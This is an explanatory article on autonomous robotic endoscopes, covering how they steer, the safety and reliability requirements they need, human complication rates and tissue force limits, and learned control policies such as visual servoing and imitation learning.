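# Autonomous endoscopy: reliability and safety requirements for learned robot control

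## How an autonomous endoscope works

An endoscope is a tube with a camera and a light at its tip. Clinicians use it to look inside the body, usually through a natural opening. A flexible endoscope can bend to follow a winding organ such as the colon or the airways of the lung. The open channel inside such an organ is called the lumen. Clinicians normally steer the endoscope by hand while watching the camera image on a screen. An autonomous endoscope does some or all of the steering itself. Its software determines from the image where the tip should go next, and motors, magnets or balloons move it there. Older systems followed rules written by engineers, but the software is increasingly a neural network trained on examples.

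The main argument for building an autonomous endoscope, made in *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* (Kume, Taira et al., 2026), is that there are too few trained endoscopists to meet demand. Clinicians in Europe and the United States perform about 19 million colonoscopies a year. Endoscopists also report injury or pain from the work, at rates of 37 to 95% in the surveys cited in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026).

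### The instrument and the passage

An adult colonoscope is about 13 mm thick and has three basic movements. The endoscopist pushes the shaft in or pulls it back, twists it about its long axis, and turns two wheels on the handle that bend the tip up or down and left or right. Endoscopists combine these movements to steer. According to *Diagnostic ileocolonoscopy* (Choy, Matharoo and Thomas-Gibson, 2020), a guide to technique from St Mark's Hospital in London, bending the tip up and twisting clockwise steers the scope to the right, while bending it down with the same twist steers it left.

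An endoscope is hard to control mainly because the operator's hands are at one end of a long flexible tube and the camera is at the other. In *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-Assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures*, Pore, Li and colleagues (2023) describe how friction, slack and the give of the tissue mean that a push at the handle may move the tip a little, not at all, or much further than expected. The shaft also presses on the wall along much of its length, mostly out of the camera's view.

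The colon makes this worse because it moves. The route from the rectum spirals through the sigmoid colon, climbs the left side of the abdomen, turns sharply at the splenic flexure, sags across the belly, turns again at the hepatic flexure and descends to the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins. The mesentery, a sheet of tissue that tethers the bowel to the back of the abdomen, stretches. When the endoscopist pushes against a bend, the shaft can bow out into a loop, which drags the bowel and hurts the patient without advancing the tip. Pushing harder at a mobile splenic flexure only sharpens the bend. Choy and colleagues' remedy for a loop is to withdraw the endoscope slowly while twisting it, so the endoscopist often has to pull back in order to advance. An autonomous system also has to handle loops correctly, even though they are behind the camera and out of its view.

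Segments of bowel collapse, and the endoscopist opens them with gas or water or by turning the patient over. If the lens touches the wall, the picture goes uniformly red, which endoscopists call "red out". Breathing also shifts the bowel. Choy and colleagues sometimes ask the patient to take a deep breath and hold it, because the pressure helps the scope past the splenic flexure.

Airways branch and narrow like a tree, and a CT scan taken beforehand maps the branches, so Yang and colleagues regard route planning there as fairly straightforward. But the map can be wrong during the procedure because the lung has changed shape since the scan. Bronchoscopists call this mismatch CT-to-body divergence, and *Innovations in Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy* lists it among the main limitations of pre-robotic navigation methods. Fine positioning near the target, where the planned route helps least, is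 harder still.

### Kinds of robot

The simplest design puts motors on an ordinary scope. Kume and colleagues mounted a standard Olympus colonoscope in a machine that pushes, twists and bends it as a hand would. This has the advantage of using a familiar instrument, but the machine still pushes the scope from behind, so it can form loops.

A magnetic endoscope avoids that by pulling from the front. Its tip holds a small magnet, and a robot arm outside the body moves a stronger one, as Ingenia's *Perfecting pain-free colonoscopies* explains. Clendening (2023), in *vise affiliated researchers conduct phase 1 trial of novel magnetic endoscope*, reported the start of a human trial at Vanderbilt University, so Kume and colleagues' statement that researchers have tested this design only in live pigs is out of date. The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, lists a publication from June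 2025. Magnets can also steer a capsule with no tube. The NaviCam system, which Chinese regulators had approved by 2020, moves a swallowed camera 28 mm long around the stomach, according to Ciuti, Skonieczna-Żydecka and colleagues (2020), in *Frontiers of Robotic Colonoscopy*.

Self-propelled devices carry the mechanism that moves them. The Endotics system crawls like an inchworm. A clamp at the rear grips the bowel wall, the body lengthens, a clamp at the front grips, the rear clamp lets go, and the body contracts. The Aer-O-Scope used gas between two balloons to push the front one forward. Its maker later withdrew it from the market. *ColoACT* (2026) used a neural network to steer a newer self-propelled device, a bevel-gear robot, through a pig's colon outside the body.

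Robotic bronchoscopes, which are thin steerable catheters or scopes on a motorised base, are the best established of these machines in the clinic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three: Monarch in 2018, Ion in 2019 and Galaxy in 2023. According to *Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions*, Ion's catheter is 3.5 mm across and contains an optical fibre that measures its shape hundreds of times a second, so the system can locate the tip without relying on the camera. Ion can also plot and display a route through the airways, but it does not drive the catheter along it. *Shape-Sensing Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy vs. Electromagnetic Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy* states that with all three systems, the bronchoscopist controls insertion and bending using a handheld or console controller.

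There is less clinical evidence for colon robots than for lung robots. Several colon robots reached the market and later left it, but new ones continue to appear. In 2026, Neptune Medical announced that its Triton system had reached the caecum in all 50 patients in its first human study, according to the trade outlet Surgical Robotics Technology. Clinicians steer the vast majority of the robots in clinical use in the lung and bowel.

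### One turn of the control loop

Kume and colleagues' system, ACRS, is a convenient example of the loop because they published its numbers. They tested it in a phantom, an artificial model of the colon.

The camera produces an image, and a computer captures it. One neural network then draws a box around the part of the picture that matters for steering. It might be the dark hole of the open lumen, a flattened gap, a wall filling the whole view, or a fold jutting in from one side. If the network finds a hole, the tip should bend toward the centre of the box. If it finds a fold on the right, the tip should bend toward the box's left edge, to get round it. A second network chooses between forward, back and stop, and picks a bending speed. Together the two networks form the policy, which is the function that turns observations into movement commands. (Other policies skip the boxes and go straight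 from image to command.)

Fixed limits then apply to the commands. ACRS advances at 6.5 mm per second and retreats at 4 mm per second, pushes or pulls with no more than 20 newtons, and bends the tip with no more than 0.5 newton-metres of torque. The motors move the shaft, the tissue gives way or resists, and the camera captures a slightly different scene. This cycle repeats every 0.05 seconds, and a scope moving forward travels about a third of a millimetre in each cycle. Engineers call this closed-loop operation because each movement changes the next image, which determines the next movement.

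Three things can go wrong in the loop, and they enter at different points.

Almost every step adds delay, so the robot acts on an image of where it was a moment earlier. The 0.05 seconds covers capturing the image, running the networks and passing messages between two computers. Before that, the video processor needs time to form the picture, and afterwards the shaft has to take up its slack before the tip responds. The end-to-end delay, from an event in front of the lens to the robot's physical response, is therefore longer than the inference latency, which is the time the policy needs to compute a command.

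Fluid, bubbles, glare and contact with the wall all remove information that the policy needs from the camera image. A network will usually output a command even when the image contains nothing useful.

The policy can make wrong decisions even when the image is good. The first ACRS network classified most kinds of scene correctly more than 95% of the time, but its accuracy for folds was as low as 74%, and the second network chose the right bending speed only about two-thirds of the time. Kume and colleagues used both networks anyway, arguing that the lower accuracy on folds was acceptable because human experts also steer by continuous correction. The argument is fair, because the main strength of a closed loop is that a slightly wrong turn shows up in the next frame and the policy can undo it. But this works only if the next frame reveals the mistake, which it doesn't when the tip is pressed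 against the wall and the image is still red a twentieth of a second later.

### Navigation, diagnosis and treatment

Moving the camera is only part of what an endoscopist does. Yang and colleagues divide a procedure into three tasks: reaching a known site, exploring the lumen for anything abnormal, and intervening, for instance by taking a biopsy. They expect reaching a known site to become autonomous first, because a human has already made the medical decision about where to go. Exploration requires medical judgement along the way.

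Autonomous navigation is different from the AI that many hospitals already use in colonoscopy. *Emerging Endorobotic and AI Technologies in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Al Zaabi, Al Maashri and colleagues, 2026) reviews products such as GI Genius, which highlight possible polyps on the screen but do not move the scope. A robot that drives itself to the caecum has completed the insertion but has not yet examined the patient.

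### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade medical robots from 0 to 5 by how much of a task the machine decides and performs. The level names below follow *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, except that level 3 has its more common name. The division of labour draws mainly on Pore and colleagues. The examples at levels 3 to 5 are hypothetical.

| Level | Division of labour | Endoscopic example |
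|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The clinician does everything | A colonoscope that a doctor steers by hand |
| 1, robot assistance | The clinician directs the motion; the robot carries it out or steadies it | A bronchoscopist driving Ion with its controller |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot performs one defined subtask under supervision | A robot that keeps its camera centred in the lumen |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The clinician sets the target; the robot plans the route, follows it and replans | A bronchoscope that drives itself to a lung nodule marked on a CT scan |
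| 4, high autonomy | The robot also finds the targets; the clinician supervises | A colonoscope that looks for polyps and steers to them |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot does everything, with no clinician in charge | An unattended colonoscopy |

A laboratory trial of the magnetic endoscope gives some idea of how much the lower steps of autonomy help. Ten non-experts tried to reach a set point in the colon within 20 minutes. EMJ reported that 58% of attempts succeeded when the operators controlled the robot directly. Most of the improvement came when the robot worked out the manoeuvring and the operator still chose where to go, which raised the success rate to 96%. With semi-autonomous navigation, it reached 100%.

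The grades are less precise than they look. Pore and colleagues put commercial robots that a clinician drives remotely at level 0. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) puts such machines at level 1. It gives that level to 42 of the 49 surgical robots it reviewed, and level 4 or 5 to none, whereas *Surgery 4.0* places the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4. Kume and colleagues gave level 4 to every ACRS run that finished without help, and level 3 to runs in which a person had to step in. Yet ACRS only performs insertion and doesn't look for disease. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante, 2026) grades each task separately and puts current robotic navigation of the colon at level 1 or 2. This approach seems more useful, since one machine can steer by itself and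 leave every diagnosis to the doctor. All these scales describe how work is divided between robot and clinician, not how well the robot does its share, so a level 4 robot may still perform badly.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is a robot's ability to perform as required, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. A system can have either without the other. A colonoscope whose software halts at the first bend is safe because it will never force its way through the bowel wall, but it is unreliable because it will never reach the caecum. A scope that reaches the caecum every time by pushing through any resistance is reliable but dangerous.

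The reported success rate depends heavily on the test conditions. Kume and colleagues ran ACRS 87 times but excluded 15 runs because lubricating gel had stuck to the lens and the software could not interpret the image. The robot completed 62 of the remaining 72 runs without help, a success rate of 86%. If the gel runs count as failures, the rate is 71%. The 86% figure applies to a robot with a clean lens in an easy configuration of the phantom, without substantial loops. The 71% figure is probably closer to what a hospital would see, since lubricant is normally used to insert a colonoscope.

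Making the robot safer can make it less reliable, and vice versa. The 20-newton cap on ACRS improves safety by limiting how hard the robot can push, however wrong its policy is. But if a tight bend needs more force than that, the robot stalls, which makes it less reliable. Raising the cap would make it more reliable but less safe. Stopping can also cause harm once the scope is inside. If a colonoscope halts with a loop in its shaft, the loop keeps stretching the mesentery until someone straightens it.

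## What can injure the patient, and how rarely it must happen

A robot can have a high success rate and still injure too many patients. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that endoscopists in the national screening programme reached the caecum in 98.3% of examinations in 2025. Perforation, a hole through the bowel wall, is far rarer than a failed insertion. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2019) reported a pooled rate of 5.8 per 10,000 colonoscopies, from 21 studies with more than 10 million patients. A robot that matched the Czech success rate but perforated the bowel in one of every ten failed runs would cause 17 perforations per 10,000 runs, about three times the human rate. Success rates also exclude injuries in successful runs, because a scope can tear the sigmoid colon and still reach the caecum.

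A safety requirement therefore has to name an injury and limit how often it happens.

### How a wrong movement injures the patient

Perforation, which lets the contents of the bowel into the abdomen, is the injury that endoscopists fear most. *Pneumothorax, Pneumomediastinum, Pneumoperitoneum, Pneumoretroperitoneum, and Cervical Emphysema After Colonoscopy*, a case report, cites complications in up to 36% of patients with perforations and death in around 7%. According to *A Pressure Sensing Device to Assist in Colonoscopic Procedures to Prevent Perforation*, perforation usually follows heavy looping, when the shaft puts too much pressure or tension on the wall. Consistent with this, the sigmoid colon and its junction with the rectum, where loops commonly form, accounted for 57 to 92% of perforations in the five hospital series (160 patients) that *Endoscopic versus surgical management of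 iatrogenic colonic perforations* reviewed. Loops form behind the camera, so a policy that uses only the image gets no warning of them. A robot could also mistake the wall for the lumen and drive the tip through it.

Loops in the endoscope shaft can injure the patient without perforating the bowel. They stretch the mesentery, and the pull can damage the spleen, which is attached to the bowel near the splenic flexure. A controller can cause this by continuing to insert the shaft after the tip has stopped advancing. If software also controls inflation, it can burst the bowel by adding too much gas.

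Most bleeding comes from taking tissue rather than from steering. Yoshida, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in complications between colonoscopy and esophagogastroduodenoscopy in Japan*, counted 20 serious bleeds in 290,470 colonoscopies without treatment. One-fifth of the examinations included a biopsy, and nine of the bleeds followed these examinations, so serious bleeding was about three times as common with a biopsy as without. A robot that only steers can still cause bleeding by dragging its tip along the wall, or by moving while an instrument is sticking out of it.

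The main worry in the lung is pneumothorax, or collapse, which happens when a tool pierces the lung's outer surface and air leaks into the space around it. The control error is usually in the tool's position. *Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions* puts the typical displacement between the CT map and the real lung at 5 to 15 mm, enough for the screen to show the tool inside a nodule when it is beside it. Airway tears are much rarer. Horinouchi, Asano and colleagues (2020), in *The Incidence of Hemorrhagic Complications Was Lower With the Guide Sheath*, recorded none in 55,335 forceps biopsies in Japan.

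A bronchoscope also partly blocks the tube the patient is breathing through, so a robot that stalls there can harm the patient. *Distribution of complications associated with types of procedure* reports that low oxygen, the most common complication, forced doctors to end 28 of 11,206 exploratory bronchoscopies. If a clamp or balloon on a self-propelled colon device fails to release after a stop command, someone has to pull the device out while it is still gripping the colon.

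If the robot withdraws too fast, or turns past a fold without imaging the wall behind it, it can miss a cancer, which then keeps growing. This harm won't appear in any count of complications during the procedure, so it needs a separate requirement, such as a minimum share of the wall that the camera must image clearly.

### How often clinicians injure patients

The pooled figure of 5.8 perforations per 10,000 covers colonoscopies whether or not the doctor removed a polyp. *Prevalence of colonoscopy-related adverse events in older adults aged over 65 years* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies with 829,765 colonoscopies and found 7.8 perforations and 23.5 bleeds per 10,000. The perforation rate was 6.7 per 10,000 in people aged 65 to 80 and 23.8 in those over 80.

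Lu and colleagues also compared colonoscopies with and without polyp removal. Perforation was about four times as common with removal (1.5 against 0.4 per 10,000), and bleeding was about fourteen times as common (7.1 against 0.5). Both perforation rates are far below the overall rate of 7.8, which would be impossible if they described the same patients, so they must come from a smaller set of studies. The ratios are more useful than the rates, but they are also rough.

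Yoshida and colleagues found seven perforations in their 290,470 colonoscopies without treatment, or 0.24 per 10,000. They counted only perforations that needed surgery or at least two days of intravenous antibiotics, and their patients were aged 50 to 75 and insured through large companies, so the true rate for all patients is probably higher. An older Japanese survey they cite recorded 200 perforations in 3.8 million colonoscopies without treatment, or about 0.5 per 10,000.

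The human benchmark can thus vary more than twentyfold depending on which colonoscopies it includes. For a robot that only inserts the scope, the figures for colonoscopies without treatment are the fairer comparison, because using 5.8 would give the robot credit for skipping treatment, the riskiest part of the procedure.

Complication rates in bronchoscopy depend even more on what the doctor is doing. *Distribution of complications* gives overall rates of 0.72% for exploratory procedures, 0.80% for biopsies and 1.21% for treatment. The rate of collapsed lung was much higher in Horinouchi and colleagues' biopsies, which were all of lesions in the outer lung, close to the surface that a tool can pierce. Li, Bai and colleagues pooled 27 studies of robotic bronchoscopy, with 2,463 nodules, in *Diagnostic performance and safety for robotic-assisted bronchoscopy in pulmonary nodules*. They found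 collapsed lung in 2.0% of cases, but it needed intervention in only 0.5% of cases.

| Procedure | Source and size | Perforation or collapsed lung, per 10,000 | Bleeding, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, over-65s | Lu and colleagues; 829,765 | 7.8 | 23.5 |
| Colonoscopy without treatment, Japan | Yoshida and colleagues; 290,470 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory bronchoscopy | *Distribution of complications*; 11,206 | 2.7 | 23 |
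| Bronchoscopy with biopsy | *Distribution of complications*; 26,895 | 8.9 | 61 |
| Therapeutic bronchoscopy | *Distribution of complications*; 7,633 | 17 | 62 |
| Forceps biopsy in the outer lung | Horinouchi and colleagues; 55,335 | 70 | 45 |
| Robotic bronchoscopy of nodules | Li and colleagues; 2,463 nodules | 200 | 10 |

The bleeding column is harder to compare across studies than the other column because the studies define bleeding differently. Horinouchi and colleagues counted only losses of more than 300 ml or bleeds that needed a transfusion. Doctors use robots for small nodules that are hard to reach, so the bottom row doesn't show that robots are more dangerous than manual control. The usual alternative for these nodules is a needle through the chest wall. In the randomised trial *Navigational Bronchoscopy versus Transthoracic Biopsy for Lung Nodules*, the needle collapsed a lung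 in 32 of 113 patients, compared with 4 of 121 for navigational bronchoscopy.

### How much force the bowel withstands

A motor controller needs limits in newtons, which a perforation rate doesn't provide. *Exerting Forces and Wall Load during Duodenoscopy for ERCP* cites a 2019 experiment in which the tip of an endoscope perforated pig colon at 14.1 newtons in a straight, I-shaped arrangement and at 46.5 newtons in an L-shaped one. The threefold difference suggests that no single number describes the bowel's strength.

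Ordinary colonoscopy comes close to these forces. *Reducing applied force in colonoscopy using a novel soft robotic colonoscope* reports that nine endoscopists working on a phantom reached peaks of about 19 newtons with a standard colonoscope and about 1.3 newtons with a soft robot. Their average force with the standard scope was under 3 newtons, so a test that reports only the average would miss the peaks that matter for safety. Peaks of 19 newtons don't routinely perforate patients, probably because the load is spread along a long stretch of shaft rather than concentrated at the tip.

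The ACRS robot caps its push at 20 newtons, which is above the lower of the two perforation figures. The cap can still help because it applies where the motors grip the shaft, and friction absorbs some of the push before it reaches the tip. But the amount absorbed depends on the loops in the shaft, so the same 20 newtons could be harmless in one patient and dangerous in another. Protecting the patient requires a limit on the force at the tissue, where a standard colonoscope has no force sensor.

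The safety margin for gas or fluid pressure is also small. According to *A hydraulically driven colonoscope*, a colon from a human cadaver shows visible damage from 6.9 kPa and bursts at about 15 kPa, starting at the caecum. Sustained pressures in ordinary colonoscopy have reached 7.6 kPa. Living bowel has muscle tone and probably tolerates more, but inflammation, diverticula (pouches in the wall) and earlier radiotherapy raise the risk of perforation. A pressure limit that is safe for healthy tissue may therefore be too high for the patients most likely to need the examination.

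### From a tolerated injury to a requirement

Risk analysis, as described in the risk-management standard ISO 14971, links a source of danger to an injury through a chain of events. For a colonoscope robot, for example, the hazard is the force of the tip. The hazardous situation arises when the tip is against the colon wall and the policy keeps commanding it forward. The harm is a perforation, which is severe because it may need surgery and can kill. The probability of this harm is the probability that the situation arises, multiplied by the probability that it then leads to a perforation. The manufacturer decides what probability is acceptable for an injury that severe and derives the robot's requirements from it.

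Nobody has set an acceptable probability of patient injury for autonomous endoscopes. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), an FDA official advises developers to reduce new risks "to an acceptable level" and suggests methods from bench tests to clinical studies, but gives no figure. The complication rates of human endoscopists are the natural source for one.

Take a limit of one perforation in 10,000 procedures, which lies between the Japanese figures without treatment and the overall pooled rate. Suppose the policy makes 10 decisions a second for 10 minutes, or 6,000 decisions per procedure. If every dangerous command caused a perforation, and each decision carried the same small, independent chance p of being dangerous, then:

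chance of perforation per procedure = 1 − (1 − p)^6,000 ≈ 6,000 × p

Setting this to 1 in 10,000 gives a p of about 1 in 60 million, which is far lower than a developer could show by scoring a network on test images.

Most dangerous commands wouldn't cause a perforation, because the tissue stretches, a force cap limits the push, or the policy backs off when the next image shows the mistake. If only one dangerous command in 100 causes a perforation, the permitted rate rises to 1 in 600,000 decisions, or one dangerous command in every 100 procedures. Safeguards such as a force cap can therefore protect the patient as much as a better policy can.

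Errors in a control loop are correlated, but the calculation treats them as independent. Two images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if the policy misreads one because the lens is against the wall, it will probably misread the next. ACRS advances at 6.5 mm per second, so one wrong command moves the tip by about two-thirds of a millimetre, which the bowel can usually absorb. Twenty wrong commands in a row move it 13 mm, which is the width of the scope.

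Suppose dangerous commands still make up 1 in 600,000, but now come in runs of 20. Fewer procedures are affected, only one in 2,000, but if half of the runs end in a perforation, the rate is 2.5 per 10,000 procedures, two and a half times the limit. The "half" is made up, like the "one in 100", but a sustained push is surely much more dangerous than a twitch. Errors also cluster by patient. A policy that fails mainly in badly prepared or inflamed bowels may have a good average and still be unsafe for those patients.

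A limit per decision is also a poor requirement because it depends on the speed of the loop. ACRS makes 20 decisions a second rather than 10, so its permitted rate per decision would be half as high, even though the danger to the patient is the same. It makes more sense to limit the dangerous episodes themselves. With the same made-up numbers, the requirement would be no more than one sustained push against the wall in 5,000 procedures. Engineers can design against such pushes and provoke them deliberately in tests, but demonstrating the rate directly would take far more procedures than the small trials run so far.

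### Reported harm from AI-assisted navigation

Al Zaabi and colleagues describe safety data on robotic endoscopes as sparse, so the closest public record of harm comes from a different kind of device. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations but doesn't move anything. Acclarent, which sold it, announced in 2021 that the software would now use machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon picks.

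Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, compared the reports that the FDA received before and after AI was added to the device. In the device's first three years or so on the market, without AI, the FDA received seven malfunction reports and one injury report. After AI was added, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both are suing. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

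Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

Integra is right about what the reports can prove. Some lack details, some are duplicates, and the FDA warns that they can't establish blame on their own. They also don't show how many operations used the device. If surgeons used TruDi in many more operations after 2021, reports would have risen even if the device had become no more dangerous. The jump from eight reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the AI's effect.

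A recall notice provides firmer evidence of a narrower problem. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), one version of the software showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The notice covers 141 units and attributes the error to a "software design change". It lists damage to the skull base and leaking brain fluid among the possible results, and it doesn't mention AI. The error doesn't obviously explain the strokes, since both of those patients were having a balloon procedure. But the recall does establish that a software change can make a navigation system misplace an instrument's tip in many hospitals at once.

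Position errors matter for endoscopes that steer themselves because the robot will act on a wrong position. A surgeon who sees the wrong position on a screen can still notice that it doesn't match the view through the endoscope. This problem could arise soonest in the lung, because in October 2025 the FDA cleared AI for the whole navigation workflow of the Ion bronchoscope, although a clinician still drives it.

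### Which human the robot should match

There are three candidates for the standard: the average endoscopist, the expert, or something safer than both.

A robot that matches the average endoscopist does no extra harm overall, which is the case for using the average as the standard. It could still do extra harm at some hospitals, because Manfredi and colleagues describe performance as varying significantly between operators. A hospital that replaced its best endoscopist with an average robot would make its patients less safe, even though the national figures wouldn't change.

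Matching an expert avoids this and is a natural aim for a policy that learned by copying experts, but the target is hard to define. No perforation rate for experts is as reliable as the rate for all endoscopists, because perforations are so rare that an individual's record is mostly luck. At 5.8 perforations per 10,000 colonoscopies, an endoscopist who does 500 a year would expect one about every three and a half years.

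People who want the robot to be safer than any human can point to errors that humans don't make. The new risks Agler lists include a machine error that takes effect before anyone can interrupt it, a failure to adapt to unusual anatomy, and clinicians who defer to the machine when it is wrong. A flaw in a control policy can also endanger far more patients than those on one tired endoscopist's list, because every hospital that installs the policy gets the flaw.

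The strongest reason to accept a lower standard is access. Al Zaabi and colleagues note that trained staff are scarce in underserved regions, and that colorectal cancer kills more than 900,000 people a year. Agler lists care in remote places without expert clinicians among the potential benefits of autonomy. Where there is no endoscopist, the alternative to the robot may be no colonoscopy. At the pooled human perforation rate, and with 7% of perforations fatal, about 4 patients in 100,000 would die of a perforation. A robot with five times that death rate would kill about 20. If screening saved more than 20 lives per 100,000 people examined, a community with no other option would still be better off with the robot.

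But the sum leaves out that a place without an endoscopist may not have a surgeon either. Perforations are more deadly when diagnosis and treatment are late, so the 7% would probably be higher there. Someone also has to remove the polyps the robot finds and take over when it stalls. And sometimes a stool test is available instead, which needs no endoscopist and can pick out the people worth sending to a distant hospital.

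The most defensible standard is the care that the patient would otherwise get for the same task. In a well-staffed hospital, a robot that only inserts the endoscope should cause perforations no more often than the local endoscopists do in purely visual examinations. A clinic with no endoscopist could justify a higher rate, provided it can get a patient with a perforation to surgery in time.

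## How learned policies turn images into motion

How often a robot pushes against the bowel wall depends largely on the policy that chooses its movements. The policy can be a geometric rule, or a neural network trained on expert demonstrations or by trial and error in a simulator. The newest policies are general image-and-text models adapted to endoscopy. Each kind is weakest in situations that its rule or training data did not cover.

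### Visual servoing

Visual servoing steers the endoscope using the position of a target in the image. In the colon, the target is usually the centre of the lumen, which tends to be the darkest part of the picture because it is furthest from the light. If the dark patch is right of centre, the tip bends right until the patch is in the middle. ACRS similarly steers towards the centre of a box.

The controller starts from the error e, which is the offset in pixels between the target's position s and its desired position s*, normally the image centre:

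e = s − s*

It then tries to make the error shrink at a rate proportional to its size. *Automatic laser steering for middle ear surgery* (2022) gives the rule for a surgical laser, but it is the same for an endoscope:

rate of change of e = −λe

The engineer chooses the gain λ. With λ at 0.5 per second, an offset of 100 pixels falls to about 61 pixels after one second and 37 after two.

To turn pixels into motor commands, the controller needs the image Jacobian J, a matrix of how far the target shifts in the image when each motor turns slightly. The command is then:

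motor speed = −λ J⁺ e

J⁺, the pseudo-inverse of J, converts a desired shift in the image into motor movement. If one degree of motor rotation shifts the target by 4 pixels, the controller responds to a 100-pixel offset by turning the motor at 12.5 degrees per second in the direction that reduces it. A flexible endoscope responds differently as its shape changes, so the controller in *Autonomous Intelligent Navigation for Flexible Endoscopy Using Monocular Depth Guidance* (2023) keeps updating its model of the scope during the procedure.

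*Autonomous Intraluminal Navigation of a Soft Robot using Deep-Learning-based Visual Servoing* (Lazo, Lai and colleagues, 2022) combines this method with a neural network that outlines the lumen. The researchers estimated J by moving each cable a little and watching the target shift. Their robot advances only when the lumen's centre is within 15 pixels of the image centre. It completed every run through silicone models of the ureter, but took about three and a half minutes to travel 13 cm through an S-shaped one.

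The tip's largest deviation from the centreline of the S-shaped model averaged 4.35 mm, which Lazo and colleagues took as a sign that the robot had avoided the walls. But the robot is 10 mm thick and they give the channel's width as 15 mm, which leaves only 2.5 mm on each side. The robot probably touched the wall, unless the position measurements were inaccurate.

Sharp bends are difficult for the controller because the error e contains a direction but no distance. When the lumen curves left, the deepest visible point moves to the left of the image while the bend is still ahead. The controller immediately turns to centre that point, which aims the tip at the inside wall of the bend. Lazo and colleagues saw their robot correct its course too early at curves, which delayed the robot, and they attributed the early corrections to the lack of depth information.

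The method also fails when the camera faces the wall. Even a uniformly red image has a darkest region, so the controller can still find a "target" and steer towards a shadow or a blood vessel. If the false target is near the image centre, a rule like Lazo and colleagues' would also allow the robot to advance. Van der Stap, Rozeboom and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility of automated target centralization in colonoscopy*, name motion blur as another cause of failure. Their software tries to predict whether an image contains useful information before acting on it.

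Van der Stap and colleagues also found that endoscopists don't always want the lumen in the centre, because they sometimes use the wall on purpose to advance the scope. Eighteen people tried the system on a plastic colon and could turn on automatic centring by holding a button. Experts used it for a median of 4.0% of the insertion time, typically for about half a second at a time. Van der Stap and colleagues attributed the low use to lack of practice, but it may also reflect that centring is only a small part of steering a colonoscope.

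### Imitation learning

An imitation-learning policy learns from recordings of an expert driving the robot rather than following an explicit rule about the lumen. Each recorded image is paired with the command the expert gave. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's next command from the current image.

*ColoACT* is a more elaborate version. Its developers recorded 214 runs in which people steered the self-propelled robot through excised pig colons. The policy receives three versions of each camera image:

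- the colour image itself;
- a depth map, in which a network trained on other images estimates which parts of the scene are nearer or further away;
- a fold-edge map, which marks where the estimated depth changes steeply.

A fold that looks like a gentle slope in the depth map stands out as a ridge in the fold-edge map. Both maps come from the colour image of the robot's only camera. They make the shape of the bowel easier for the policy to use but add no new measurements, so when fluid covers the lens, the colour image and both maps degrade.

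The policy outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Instead of predicting only the next command, it predicts the next 16, which is called an action chunk. At 15 predictions per second, a chunk covers just over a second. The policy predicts a new chunk at every step, so after the first second there are 16 predictions for any given moment, made from 16 successive images. ColoACT executes their plain average:

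a(t) = [â₀(t) + â₁(t) + … + â₁₅(t)] / 16

where a(t) is the command at time t and âᵢ(t) is the prediction for time t that the policy made i steps earlier. Suppose that 15 of the predictions give a turning speed of 0.2, and the newest gives 1.0 because of a flash of glare. The average is (15 × 0.2 + 1.0) / 16 = 0.25, so the robot barely reacts to the glare.

The developers tested the policy on four pig colons, each about 60 cm long, that were not used in training. They compared different inputs, and compared chunking with plain behaviour cloning.

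| Policy | Inputs | Success, straight (48 trials) | Success, curved (40 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks, averaged | Colour | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| Chunks, averaged | Colour and depth | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Chunks, averaged | Colour, depth and fold edges | 85.4% | 72.5% |
| Plain behaviour cloning | Colour, depth and fold edges | 45.8% | 57.5% |

Both the richer inputs and the chunking helped, and chunking also made the steering much smoother. Jerk, a measure of how abruptly the turning command changes, fell from 63.9 to 4.7 (arbitrary units) in straight sections and from 58.9 to 4.5 in curved ones. Plain behaviour cloning often lost its way where the wall had few visible features.

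The robot succeeded less often on harder routes. It got round a single 90-degree turn in 7 of 10 attempts, two bends in a row in 6 of 10, and three in 3 of 10. This matters because in a human colonoscopy the scope has to pass the sigmoid colon and two flexures in a single run.

Excised bowel doesn't contract or move with breathing, so the policy cannot have learned to handle either motion. The robot has no force sensor, so the recordings don't show how hard the experts let it press on the bowel wall. A policy that copies their commands cannot detect when the same command does more damage in stiffer or more fragile tissue. The developers plan to add force sensing and to test the robot in living animals or people, where the policy would encounter bowel contractions and varying lubrication for the first time.

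### Why small errors grow

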